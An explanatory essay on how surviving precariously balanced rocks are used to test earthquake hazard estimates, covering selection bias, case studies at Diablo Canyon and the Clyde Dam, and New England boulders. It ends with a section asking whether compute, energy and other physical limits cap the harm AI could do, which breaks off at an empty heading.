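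There is evidence that faults can slip faster than Beresnev's maximum. Vassiliou reproduces nine estimates of slip speed from models of eight earthquakes, and all of them are higher, ranging from 2.3 to 12 m/s. The ground beside a fault moves at about half the slip speed, so these estimates imply ground velocities of 1.1 to 6 m/s. Beresnev says his limit would need revising if there were compelling evidence of faster slip. But he criticises models like Duan and Day's because their friction and initial stress are poorly known and often chosen almost arbitrarily.

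That criticism also applies to the model Andrews and colleagues used, but some of its inputs are themselves limited. Friction cannot fall below zero, and a fault cannot store more shear stress than the amount that makes it slip. Setting both to their extremes raises the calculated limit on ground motion by a third, so uncertainty about them cannot raise it indefinitely. The fault's shape and the rock's strength have no such clear bounds, though geologists can narrow the range of plausible values with surveys and laboratory tests. Longer earthquake records would help test the model, but the limit does not depend on the largest earthquake recorded.

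Underground nuclear explosions provide a separate check on how fast a ground motion rock can transmit. Close to an explosion, the ground has moved at up to 80 m/s, but the rock there deforms permanently. Farther out, the motion weakens until the rock behaves almost elastically, which happens in granite at about 6 to 10 m/s. Vassiliou suggests that this is the highest velocity a shallow earthquake could produce. Most of his other physical estimates lie between 3 and 6 m/s. If strong granite can transmit 6 m/s or more, any lower limit at a granite site would have to come from the fault.

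Even a precise limit on ground motion would leave most of the hazard curve unchanged. At Yucca Mountain, the mean curve stays below the horizontal limit of 3.6 m/s for return periods up to about 3 million years. The balanced rocks there can be used to test estimates of far weaker shaking, which any fault capable of a large earthquake can easily produce nearby. A physical limit therefore cannot show that the estimated rate of such shaking is too high.

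## Can surviving rocks mislead?

The case against the estimated rates of moderate shaking depends on the rocks, but geologists can study only those still standing, and they seek out the most precarious. Both kinds of selection favour rocks that survived by luck. Suppose a hazard estimate is correct and gives each of 50 equally fragile rocks a 5% chance of surviving to the present. On average, two or three will still be standing. A geologist who finds one and tests it as though it had been the only rock will wrongly reject the estimate.

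### One lucky rock among many

When 50 rocks each have a 5% chance of surviving, the chance of finding at least one survivor depends on how strongly their survival is correlated. If they survive independently of one another, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If they all receive the same shaking and respond to it identically, the chance is only 5%.

Neighbouring rocks lie between these extremes. They go through the same earthquakes, but one may fall in shaking that leaves another upright. To show how much this matters, the middle row of the table assumes 50 copies of the invented rock from the earlier survival calculation, all at one site. The hazard curve is scaled so that each copy has a 5% chance of surviving.

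| How the 50 rocks are related | Chance that at least one is standing |
|---|---|
| Independent fates | 92% |
| Same earthquakes, independent responses | 47% |
| Same earthquakes, identical responses | 5% |

Rocks at a single site therefore belong between the last two rows. Rocks gathered across a region are closer to the first row, though their survival is somewhat correlated because a great earthquake on the San Andreas shakes many sites at once. Baker and colleagues' 5% threshold is for a single feature, so it is too lenient for a rock that someone picked from a large population because it looked surprising.

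A large number of rocks makes a lucky survivor more likely, but only up to a limit. The chance that at least one of *n* rocks survives is at most *n* times the chance for each, even if their survival is correlated. If each great earthquake had a 50% chance of toppling the Palmdale rock, its chance of surviving 50 of them was about 1 in 10¹⁵. Even if 10,000 such rocks had once stood in California, the chance of finding one today would be at most about 1 in 100 billion.

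Selecting the most surprising of 3,000 rocks weakens the constraint by a factor of less than four. A rock chosen in advance contradicts a hazard estimate at the 5% level if the estimate implies three topplings during the rock's lifetime. For the most surprising of 3,000, the estimate must imply ln(20 × 3,000), or 11, topplings. Correcting for selection therefore removes many of the milder conflicts between rocks and hazard estimates, but not the largest.

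A rock that survived by luck is still good evidence that its site escaped strong shaking in the past, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that the long-term rate of such shaking is low.

### Counting the rocks that fell

Geologists could avoid the problem if they knew how many rocks had once been equally fragile. If there had been 50 and six were still standing, that alone would be evidence against the estimate, because if the estimate were correct and the rocks survived or fell independently, the chance of six or more surviving would be about 4%.

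The band of at least 60 formations between the Elsinore and San Jacinto faults shows how a count could help. According to the hazard estimates of the time, a rock there that had been precarious for 10,000 years had a 1.8% chance of surviving. If all 60 were that old and that fragile, the estimates would imply that roughly 3,300 such formations had once stood in the strip and that more than 3,200 had fallen, leaving debris that geologists could look for.

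Boulders toppled by earthquakes are hard to count because erosion also topples boulders and eventually destroys the fallen ones. Dating can help separate the causes, because an earthquake exposes fresh surfaces on many pedestals at once, whereas slow weathering exposes them at different times. Dating also shows which standing rocks were already freestanding when a particular earthquake struck.

The count is even harder for boulders that glaciers left behind. *New Methods for Analyzing Precariously Balanced Rocks in the Eastern U.S.* describes 47 balanced rocks that retreating ice set in place in the north-eastern United States. Their maximum ages are well known, but nobody knows how many boulders were originally balanced, because one that has toppled may look like any other boulder.

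Another remedy is to survey every rock on an outcrop, sturdy or fragile. Chen, McPhillips and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Statistical Analysis of Precariously Balanced Rocks at Centennial Bluff, CA*, used a drone and image-recognition software to do this at a granite outcrop near the Nevada border. They measured each rock's height-to-width ratio, a rough guide to its fragility, and found two peaks in the distribution. They think a large earthquake toppled the slender rocks and left the squat ones, which form the peak at lower ratios, and that the slender rocks in the other peak have formed since. The spacing of fractures in the granite might also explain the two peaks, and the team was still adding field measurements. If they are right about the earthquake, the slenderest rocks there are also the youngest, and their survival can't rule out strong shaking before they formed.

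Brune (2008) notes in *Precarious Rock Toppling Accelerations in Southern Nevada and the Eastern Mojave* that precarious rocks in the Mojave are usually missing within about 15 km of the San Andreas fault. The band of surviving rocks midway between the Elsinore and San Jacinto faults fits the same pattern. If the rocks had survived by luck, they should be scattered wherever the stone is suitable. The pattern is therefore good evidence that earthquakes control which rocks survive, but it is weaker evidence about the absolute level of shaking, because a hazard estimate that was too high everywhere by the same factor would predict a similar pattern.

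Selection hardly affects the evidence from the gas cavities at Yucca Mountain, because broken cavities would have remained visible in the tunnel wall. Unlike some catastrophes, an earthquake that topples rocks also leaves people alive to study them.

### Rocks that are sturdier than they look

Rocks that survive are also more likely to be ones whose fragility has been overestimated. Suppose 100 rocks look equally precarious. Ninety are as fragile as they look, and each has a 1% chance of surviving. The other ten have a broad hidden contact, or are wedged or cemented in place, and each has a 50% chance. On average, about one of the 90 and five of the ten will survive, so about 85% of the standing rocks will be sturdier than they look.

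Averaging the survival probability over the possible fragilities gives 5.9% in this example instead of 1%. But an analyst has to know what fraction of the original rocks were sturdier than they looked, and an estimate based only on the survivors is too high. In shake-table tests in Reno, granite boulders fell more easily than the model predicted. This is only partly reassuring, because thousands of years of earthquakes had not already removed the weakest of those boulders.

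Pulling on a rock is the best check for wedging or cement. A bonded rock would resist more strongly than its weight and shape could explain, and the force would drop suddenly when the bond broke. The tests by Anooshehpoor and colleagues near Yucca Mountain roughly confirmed earlier estimates of the shaking needed to topple the rocks there. A successful test shows that a rock can tip freely today, but not that it could 5,000 years ago, because natural cement may have weathered away since. Crews are also least willing to pull on the most fragile rocks.

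People have also toppled balanced rocks. Researchers admitted in American Scientist that they tried to tip such rocks over when they were younger, and said that people who try often succeed. Toppling removes the best evidence against a high hazard estimate, so it makes past shaking look stronger than it was. But it could also distort surveys of places without precarious rocks. Brune searched near historical earthquakes mostly from roads, where visitors could most easily have pushed rocks over. Vandalism would explain the lack of precarious rocks only if it had been more thorough near the earthquakes than elsewhere.

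A rock that people had set upright would be a more serious problem, since it would appear to have survived earthquakes that happened before it was placed. People are unlikely to have set up a boulder weighing several tons in rough country, and its varnish and cosmic-ray ages would probably not match its present position. Erosion changes how rocks are balanced far more often than people do, and old surfaces on the pedestal are the main evidence against a recent change.

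### The ground beneath the rock

A rock's survival is evidence only about shaking at its own outcrop, so a rock standing on granite cannot show that a town on soft sediment in the next valley is safe. Researchers can avoid this mistake by calculating the hazard curve for the ground the rock stands on. If the rock's survival is inconsistent with that curve, they can correct the earthquakes assumed in the model or its predictions of shaking on hard rock, and then estimate the effect of sediment separately.

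Geologists who search for precarious rocks may unintentionally be choosing places that shake less than average. Researchers can test for this with instruments, as Stirling and colleagues did in the Mojave.

Topography often has the opposite effect. Many balanced rocks stand on ridges or at cliff edges, which tend to amplify shaking. If a rock survived on a ridge that doubled the shaking, the level ground nearby probably shook less, and the constraint there is stronger than it appears. This argument works only if the ridge amplifies shaking that can topple the rock. A ridge responds most strongly to waves about as long as it is wide. For a ridge 300 m across, in rock that carries shear waves at 1,500 m/s, those waves have a frequency of about five cycles a second. Each push lasts only a tenth of a second and would have to reach about 1.3 g to topple the 2 m block in the earlier example. Such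 a ridge could greatly increase the PGA with little effect on a large rock.

Shaking can also differ greatly over short distances beside a fault. The seismologist Julian Lozos visited the site of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California two days after the largest, of magnitude 7.1. He found that rocks from pebbles to boulders had moved without leaving drag marks on the desert floor. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Strong Shaking at Fault Stepover Has Rocks—Briefly—Defying Gravity* (2025), he and his colleagues attribute this to a step-over in the fault, where they say a rupture can produce very localised accelerations stronger than gravity. A balanced rock outside such a patch could survive an earthquake that threw boulders into the air within the patch.

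### Tests in real earthquakes

An earthquake near a known precarious rock can test several of these doubts at once. The best tests use rocks documented before the earthquake, because geologists then know where to look for any that fell.

Brune called the 1999 Hector Mine earthquake the first such test and an approximate field calibration. He had described the rocks at Granite Pass before they fell, so selection cannot explain why the result matched his prediction. The result is good evidence that these rocks were neither cemented nor much sturdier than they looked. But it came from one site, and the instrument was near the rocks rather than beside them.

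*Displaced rocks, strong motion, and the mechanics of shallow faulting* (2002) used displaced rocks to estimate the shaking close to the Hector Mine rupture, where there were few instruments. The researchers looked for loose rocks that had slid across the desert surface and used the slope and friction to calculate the minimum acceleration that could have moved them. On level ground with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a rock slides only if the acceleration exceeds 0.6 g. A displaced rock therefore sets a lower limit on the shaking, not an upper limit as a standing rock does.

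Brune also compared standing rocks with the shaking that ground-motion models predicted for older earthquakes, including those of 1812 and 1857 on the San Andreas and the 1952 Kern County earthquake. The rocks implied weaker shaking than some models predicted, though the limits they placed on shaking were generally consistent with the accelerations recorded in the large earthquakes in Turkey and Taiwan. This comparison tests the models more than the rocks, because no instruments recorded the 1812 and 1857 earthquakes and a rock that survived them may have been sturdier than Brune thought.

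### Three boulders in Antelope Valley

Three large precarious rocks survived the magnitude 6.0 Antelope Valley earthquake of 2021, although its epicentre was less than 4 miles away. The rocks stand on cliff edges near the California–Nevada border, where Brune had photographed them in the 1990s. Daniel Trugman, a seismologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, expected to find them on the ground when he climbed to the site. The university's *Perfectly precarious positions* reports that classical toppling models had predicted that they would fall. Newer models, which also account for how long each push lasts, predicted that the large rocks would stand and the small ones would fall. Trugman said the newer models' prediction was "roughly what we found".

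Size mattered because, for blocks of the same shape, a larger one takes faster ground motion to topple, as a rough calculation shows. The simple ground-motion model in Baker's two-fault example gives a median PGA of about 0.3 g for a magnitude 6 earthquake 6 km away. The formula that Baker and colleagues fitted to recordings on rock then gives a typical PGV of about 17 cm/s. If two slender blocks of the same shape both start to rock at 0.1 g, a brief push must bring the ground to about 36 cm/s to topple one that is 2 m tall, but to only about 11 cm/s to topple one that is 20 cm tall. The three boulders in Antelope Valley were nearer the larger size. Trugman estimated that one was six feet tall and eleven feet across, and that another was seven feet tall.

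The survival of the three boulders is evidence against any method that judges large rocks by PGA alone, including some of the early comparisons with hazard maps. It supports the newer models only weakly, because a model that made every rock too sturdy would also have predicted that the boulders would stand. The prediction that small rocks fall is a stronger test, but Trugman noted that small precarious rocks are harder to find and identify.

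A magnitude 7 earthquake with the same PGA would typically have a PGV of about 30 cm/s, much closer to the velocity needed to topple the 2 m block. Large rocks are therefore better evidence about long pulses from big earthquakes than about brief, sharp shaking from moderate ones nearby. Such brief shaking could still damage a stiff, low building.

### Omak Rock

Seismologists had made a similar mistake with Omak Rock, a granite boulder of about 40 tons on a narrow support in northern Washington. It stood through the earthquake of December 1872, the largest in the historical record of eastern Washington. No instrument recorded that earthquake, and its location became important in the 1970s when utilities proposed nuclear plants in the state. A safety report for one of them, the Washington Public Power Supply System's *Washington Earthquakes* (1977), assessed the horizontal acceleration needed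 to overturn the rock. Researchers used the rock's survival to put an upper limit on how hard the ground had shaken there, and so to limit how close the epicentre could have been.

Weichert (1994), in *Omak Rock and the 1872 Pacific-Northwest Earthquake*, calculated how the boulder would move during shaking. He found that it could have survived far stronger motion than the earlier work had concluded, and might have stood within a few kilometres of the epicentre. Its survival therefore could not rule out a nearby source.

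Later evidence put the earthquake elsewhere. *The December 1872 Washington State Earthquake* (Bakun, Haugerud and colleagues, 2002) used reports of the earthquake's effects at 67 places to estimate a magnitude of 6.8 and a source most probably near the south end of Lake Chelan. *LiDAR and paleoseismology solve earthquake mystery in the Pacific Northwest, USA* (Sherrod, Blakely and Weaver, 2021) reported a fault scarp in the same area, near the town of Entiat. Radiocarbon and tree-ring dates show that the fault last moved between 1856 and 1873.

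Omak Rock is about 65 km from the earthquake centre that Bakun and colleagues calculated. Their formula gives an intensity there of about VII on the Modified Mercalli scale, which describes shaking by its effects. Shaking of that intensity can damage poorly built houses, but it is well below what Weichert thought the rock could withstand. His analysis predicts that the rock would survive, but the static approach might have predicted the same at that distance. The rock's survival therefore doesn't show which approach is right, and the case against the earlier conclusions rests on Weichert's mechanics.

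### A spire that fell late

One published case of a fall, with photographs from before and after, comes from the Trona Pinnacles, a group of tufa pillars in the California desert. The magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest rupture passed within 4 km of them in 2019. *Toppling of a Trona Pinnacles Spire* (2022) reports that the earthquake damaged several pinnacles, but one spire stood until June 2020, when it toppled in an aftershock of only magnitude 5.5.

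The larger earthquake may have cracked the spire, or the aftershock may have shaken it unusually hard. Gradual weakening is plausible because *Seismic response of rock towers at the Trona Pinnacles* (2025) found signs of weakened material around the bases of slender towers. If the larger earthquake did weaken the spire, a geologist who tested it in early 2020 would have found it very fragile, noted that it had survived a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, and concluded that the 2019 shaking was weaker than it really was. This error is less likely with free-standing boulders because they are not bonded to their pedestals, though an earthquake can still chip the edge on which a boulder rocks and leave it standing but less stable.

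## Have the rocks changed hazard estimates and designs in use?

Despite these doubts, engineers relied on balanced rocks to decide how much shaking the Clyde Dam in New Zealand must withstand, using a method first developed for Yucca Mountain. A study near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California extended the method, but its result has had much less practical effect.

### A slab near a nuclear plant

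The seven chert slabs at Double Rock stand about 6 km from the offshore Hosgri fault, which accounts for most of the earthquake hazard at the site. The plant is about as far from the fault and stands on similar ground, so Rood and colleagues could use the slabs to test the kinds of estimates the plant relies on. They took a hazard model that the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had completed in 2015 and combined it with a ground-motion model that allows for lasting differences between sites.

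The model's logic tree included slip rates from 0.6 to 3.1 mm a year for the Hosgri fault. Its estimates of median PGA for a magnitude 7 earthquake 5 km away ranged from 0.27 to 0.50 g.

The most fragile slab, DRW1, has a 50% chance of toppling at about 0.45 g. Its fragility age is about 21,000 years, so it rules out any hazard curve that implies toppling more often than once every 7,000 years. The table shows how removing those curves changed the estimated PGA for a 10,000-year return period.

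| | Before the test | After the test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 1.02 g | 0.74 g | 27% |
| 5th fractile | 0.47 g | 0.44 g | 6% |
| 95th fractile | 1.51 g | 0.97 g | 36% |
| Width of the 5th–95th range | 1.04 g | 0.53 g | 49% |

Nearly all the narrowing came from the top of the range, because the evidence can only count against high estimates. The 27% reduction is in the shaking at the site, although AGU's press release *Precariously balanced rocks inform earthquake risk* (2020) describes it as a reduction in the size of the earthquakes.

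The size of the reduction depends on the slab's fragility and age, both of which were uncertain. Because the slab's contact was hidden, the team assumed that the PGA with an even chance of toppling it was between 0.27 and 0.74 g. The mean fell by 8% when they assumed the sturdiest slab and the youngest age, and by 51% when they assumed the most fragile slab and the oldest age.

A preliminary comparison had suggested a much larger effect. It put 93% of the logic tree's weight in conflict with DRW1, assuming that the hazard curves never cross. If only the lowest 7% of the curves had survived the test, they would all give less than about 0.5 g at a return period of 10,000 years, but the mean after the test was 0.74 g. The 93% and the 0.74 g can both be right only if many curves cross, with some giving a low rate of the moderate shaking that topples DRW1 but a relatively high rate of stronger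 shaking. An engineer would want to examine those branches before relying on the 27% figure.

### What the plant's owner and regulator did

PG&E helped to fund the study and employed three of its authors, but it has not adopted the reduction. A 2022 California law extended the plant's operation to 2030 and required a new seismic assessment. PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Updated Seismic Assessment* (2024) kept the 2015 ground-motion model and raised the estimated hazard. New offshore surveys suggested that the Hosgri fault slips an average of about 2.1 mm a year, rather than the 1.7 mm assumed in 2015. The assessment therefore increased the fault's contribution to the hazard by 30%. This raised the rates on the hazard curve used to calculate the plant's risk by 13.5%, and the estimated shaking by a few per cent.

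The assessment's reference list does not include the Double Rock study. The team almost certainly knew of the study, because two of its authors, Albert Kottke and Chris Madugo, sponsored the assessment and a third, Norman Abrahamson, sat on its peer review panel. The team may have left it out because the assessment covered the inputs to the hazard model, such as slip rates and ground-motion formulas, whereas balanced rocks are used to test the model's output.

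The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the 2015 hazard estimate in 2016. In January 2019 it concluded from PG&E's updated seismic risk analysis that no further regulatory action was needed. Both decisions came before the Double Rock study, so the commission did not consider the rocks in either one.

The Independent Peer Review Panel (2026), a group of specialists from California agencies, has since pressed for a higher estimate, arguing that the best evidence puts the Hosgri slip rate at 2.6 mm a year. PG&E has calculated that this rate would raise the plant's estimated shaking by 6% over the 2015 value, compared with 3% for its own update. The reduction from DRW1 is several times larger than either increase.

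The slip rate also affects what DRW1's survival implies about shaking. Some branches probably passed the test because their low slip rates meant few earthquakes, even though the shaking in each was fairly strong. The panel considers several of the sites used to estimate the lower slip rates unreliable. At 2.6 mm a year, the slab would have been through about 50% more earthquakes than at 1.7 mm, and its survival would be evidence for weaker shaking in each one. Analysts updating the plant's hazard estimate would need to use the slab and the slip-rate evidence together, or they might keep branches that the offshore surveys contradict.

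### The Clyde Dam

The Clyde Dam, New Zealand's largest concrete dam, supplies about 6% of the country's electricity. Engineers designed it in the 1980s for a peak ground acceleration (PGA) of 0.54 g. In 2012, a new analysis gave a preliminary PGA of 0.96 g for a 10,000-year return period. Stirling, McVerry and colleagues (2020), in *First-Time Use of Precariously-Balanced Rocks to Constrain Seismic Hazard Estimates*, attribute most of the increase to a revised location for the nearby Dunstan Fault and to hanging-wall effects, the stronger shaking expected on the block of crust above a sloping fault. International reviewers recommended updating the hazard model and evaluating it with fragile geological features, according to Water Power Magazine's *A world first for Clyde Dam*.

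Stirling's team describes the outcome in *First Use of Fragile Geologic Features to Set the Design Motions* (2021). The seven balanced rocks near the dam stand on the fault's upper block, where hanging-wall effects should have strengthened the shaking. The final analysis put their fragility ages at 24,000 to 66,000 years, long enough for at least two large earthquakes on it. The team combined their toppling accelerations into a fragility curve for a typical rock, then removed every branch of the logic tree that gave such a rock less than a 5% chance of surviving 24,000 years.

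Under that rule, a branch fails if it predicts that shaking strong enough to topple the rocks occurs more than about once every 8,000 years. The rocks are therefore nearly old enough to test the 10,000-year design level directly. The remaining branches gave a mean of 0.55 g, 43% below the preliminary figure. The team recommended 0.55 g as the dam's safety evaluation earthquake, the level of shaking used to assess its safety.

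The rocks account for only part of the reduction, because the team also adopted newer ground-motion models and made other changes to the hazard analysis. According to SCEC's 2015 summary of the project, the team removed the hanging-wall effects from an interim version of the model because of the rocks. If the final model kept that change, the rocks influenced the result twice, because the team used them first to shape the model and then to eliminate some of its branches.

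The fragility estimates are another concern, because the team assigned each rock a single toppling acceleration. Rood and colleagues had warned that this method can make a rock seem too fragile and lead analysts to reject sound hazard curves. For DRW1, the method gave 0.23 g, about half the value from the full fragility curve. A similar error at Clyde would have made the reduction too large. However, the team also made the test more lenient by applying the youngest of the seven ages and checking only whether one typical rock would survive, although all seven had survived.

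The final figure is almost the same as the dam's original design level, which the University of Otago (2021) attributes to chance. Stirling concluded that the dam needed no strengthening. The rocks therefore helped to change the official design motions without changing the dam. If engineers had worked from the preliminary figure, they would have had to check whether the dam could withstand nearly twice the shaking it was designed for.

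### Thirteen boulders in New England

Balanced rocks do not always conflict with hazard estimates. In *Use of Precariously Balanced Rocks to Constrain Postglacial Earthquake Magnitudes*, Stirling and Pratt (2026) studied 13 boulders that retreating ice left in Massachusetts, New Hampshire and south-western Maine between 18,000 and 13,000 years ago. They found the boulders consistent with the US Geological Survey's National Seismic Hazard Model, which predicts shaking strong enough to topple them only on timescales longer than their ages.

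The contrast with California may mean that the national model is more accurate in New England. Stirling and Pratt suggest that the boulders may instead be too young to reveal the same errors. At the 5% threshold, a boulder that has stood for 15,000 years can rule out the model's rate of toppling shaking only if that rate is higher than once in 5,000 years. If the model gave a return period of 10,000 years and the true value were 30,000, the boulder would still have a 22% chance of surviving under the model. It therefore could not rule out the model's rate, even though that rate would be three times too high.

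The two regions also differ in how many strong earthquakes each rock has survived. Much of the dispute near the San Andreas fault is about whether a site shakes equally hard in dozens of great earthquakes. A New England boulder may not have been shaken strongly at all since the ice retreated, so its survival is little evidence on that question.

Stirling and Pratt also used the boulders to map the largest earthquakes that could have occurred in the region since the ice retreated. A related study, *New Methods for Analyzing Precariously Balanced Rocks in the Eastern U.S.*, applies the approach to 47 rocks across the north-eastern states. For each place near a rock, the researchers find the largest magnitude an earthquake there could have had without toppling the rock.

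In the simple ground-motion model from Baker's two-fault example, the magnitude limit rises with distance. For a boulder that topples at 0.2 g, the median shaking reaches that level in a magnitude 5.8 earthquake at 10 km, 6.7 at 30 km or 7.4 at 50 km. These figures illustrate the method and are not limits for New England, where the older, colder crust carries shaking farther. Even with a suitable model, a limit based on the median is not strict, because half of all earthquakes at that magnitude and distance would shake the boulder less.

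A single boulder therefore gives a tight limit only for earthquakes nearby, and a map of the region needs boulders spread across it.

### Why the national model does not use the rocks

The US national model does not take balanced rocks as an input. Its developers estimate the hazard from faults, past earthquakes, measurements of the deforming crust and ground-motion models, and researchers then use the rocks to test the estimates. Pratt's employer, the US Geological Survey, produces the model and does some of this testing itself. Its scientists compare the north-eastern rocks with the model's hazard curves and calculate each rock's chance of surviving the individual earthquakes that contribute most to those curves.

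The most direct explanation from the model's leadership is Mark Petersen's view that it was too early to include the Lovejoy Buttes results. Another obstacle is practical, because a national map needs a value for every location, while a rock provides evidence of shaking at only one outcrop. If a model fails at that outcrop, the analyst has to decide whether the error lies in the regional ground-motion model, the rate of earthquakes on one fault or a peculiarity of the site, and each choice changes the map differently. Rood and colleagues point out that there is also no accepted method for refining a hazard estimate with geological data. Stirling said in Water Power Magazine that researchers still needed cheaper and faster ways to date the rocks and measure their fragility.

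Keeping the rocks out of the model also leaves them available to test it. Once analysts have adjusted a model to fit a set of rocks, its agreement with those rocks is no longer evidence that it is right.

New Zealand researchers had begun similar checks by 2004. *Use of precariously balanced rocks to test the New Zealand seismic hazard* (2004), a pilot study by the Institute of Geological & Nuclear Sciences for the country's Earthquake Commission, compared the national hazard model with the ages and toppling accelerations of balanced rocks. The method was easier to apply to the dam and the nuclear plant than to a national map, because each has one owner and one site and requires estimates of shaking with a return period of 10,000 years.

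### What if a reduction is wrong?

An estimate that is too high can force an owner to strengthen a structure that is already safe enough, using money that might have prevented more harm elsewhere. Dylan Rood, who co-wrote the Double Rock study, said in the AGU release that the dating techniques could "save huge costs in seismic engineering". If the estimate is too low, people are exposed to a danger the owner believes is under control. Stirling told the Otago Daily Times (*Earthquake scientist says Clyde Dam safe*) that dams had to be "bulletproof" even for very rare events because of what a failure would do downstream.

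If the rocks misled the team at Clyde and the preliminary estimate of 0.96 g was correct, shaking above 0.55 g would occur about once in 1,600 years instead of once in 10,000. This assumes that the rate of shaking falls tenfold each time the PGA doubles. The chance of exceeding the design level within a century would be about 6% instead of 1%. Exceeding it would not necessarily breach the dam, but the margin of safety would be much smaller than the owner thought.

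Analysts can include this doubt in the hazard estimate. In the same example, they could treat 0.55 g and 0.96 g as the 10,000-year values on two branches of a logic tree, and weight the higher branch by the chance that the rocks are misleading.

| Chance that the rocks are misleading | 10,000-year PGA on the mean hazard curve |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 g |
| 10% | 0.63 g |
| 50% | 0.81 g |
| 100% | 0.96 g |

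A 10% doubt raises the design level by about a seventh and leaves most of the reduction in place, while a 50% doubt leaves less than 40% of it. A small doubt has a disproportionate effect because the higher branch predicts strong shaking much more often. Stirling's team took a less formal precaution in its interim work at Clyde. According to SCEC's summary, it kept the hazard estimate above the level the rocks implied because the rocks' ages were uncertain.

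Owners also have more reason to fund studies of balanced rocks, which can only lower a hazard estimate or leave it unchanged, than studies that can only raise it. PG&E helped pay for the Double Rock study, and Contact Energy, which operates the Clyde Dam, funded the work there. Both companies stood to save money if the estimated hazard fell. This does not make the results wrong, and at Clyde outside reviewers asked for the rocks to be studied.

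If rocks were the only new evidence analysts used, hazard estimates would tend to fall. The rocks would correct some estimates that were too high and, through bad luck or dating errors, reduce a few that were already right, but they would not raise any that were too low. At Diablo Canyon, evidence from the offshore surveys can raise or lower the estimate, and so far it has raised it.

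## Do physical or practical limits cap the harm AI can do?

Some estimates of the hazard from artificial intelligence (AI) extend a trend far beyond anything observed, as the 1998 estimate for Yucca Mountain did for earthquakes. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes as naive one such forecast, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive within a year if the current speed-up in AI research compounds.

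The speed-up figure comes from measurements at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks there in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the test scores.

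Extrapolation magnifies that range. Suppose the pace of progress grows by the same factor every year. After three years, a factor of 1.1 would make progress 1.3 times as fast, while 2.9 would make it 24 times as fast. If analysts gave equal weight to factors of 1.1, 2 and 2.9, the highest would account for over 70% of the average pace after three years. In the same way, a minority of models with high hazard estimates accounted for most of the mean hazard at Yucca Mountain.

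Seismologists could reject the far end of the hazard curve there by calculating the most violent motion that the fault and rock could produce. The calculation was credible because it used a known mechanism, measured strengths and near-worst-case assumptions, and because independent computer codes gave similar results. Researchers have proposed at least four limits that might similarly rule out the most extreme estimates of AI harm: computing power and energy, the time that physical experiments take, the skill and materials needed for laboratory work, and the pace at which people and institutions adopt technology.

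A limit on AI's abilities would rule out only the harms that require abilities beyond that limit. It would not prevent harm that people could already do with existing models, just as a limit of 3.6 m/s on ground velocity does not protect a building that collapses at 0.5 m/s.

### Computing power and energy

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how far three kinds of improvement could go. It measures them in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power.

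| Improvement | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹² times |
| More efficient chips | About 10⁶ times |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 10⁵ times |
| All three together | About 10²³ times |

The estimate for chips has the firmest basis. Landauer's limit, a result from thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip can do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 did about 10¹³, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of up to about three million.

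Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. AI would have 300,000 times as much energy if that share rose a hundredfold and solar power captured 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

The software figure is much less certain. Forethought estimated that a person uses 10²⁴ operations to learn over a lifetime, and assumed that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, the brain learns 100,000 times as efficiently. Learning can therefore be at least as efficient as it is in the brain, just as the ground can shake at least as hard as it did in the strongest recorded earthquake. Forethought allowed a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, based on judgement rather than measurement, for better training data and for algorithms better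 than the brain's.

Ordinary chips cannot beat Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Reversible computing might get around it by not erasing information, though Forethought treats that as only a possibility. But the limit is too distant to affect most estimates of AI hazard. Similarly, a cap of 1,000 g on earthquake shaking would be just as safe to assert, but it would not have ruled out the estimate of 11 g.

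A shortage of computing power could slow AI research long before physics does. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two combine:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this extra power brings AI's share below 50%. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

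Even if Tadepalli is right, the model sets no ceiling on the speed of progress. With computing power fixed, ten times as much research labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 45 times as fast. A formula in which extra labour soon becomes worthless without more computing power would give a ceiling, but one observed doubling cannot show which formula holds when labour grows a thousandfold. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Governments could restrict computing power for research, an approach Tadepalli's analysis supports, but they would have to enforce the limit.

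AI's own weakness at research may be a tighter constraint for now. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had AI agents try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The agents' best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is good evidence that those models could not replace human researchers, but it isn't evidence of a lasting limit, because the test gives no reason why later models should stop at 15%.

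### Limits that rest on failed attempts

Some limits on what computers can do seem reliable mainly because decades of work have failed to get past them. These limits could still be exceeded, as stronger earthquakes exceeded the maximum accelerations that engineers had proposed. Other limits have been proved, and better AI will not change them. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

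Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that computational methods that generate and score large numbers of candidate solutions have improved the known bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This is a reason for caution about any limit on AI that rests mainly on people having tried and failed. AI adds a new kind of effort to the search, so past failures are a poorer guide to what is possible.

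### How long do experiments take?

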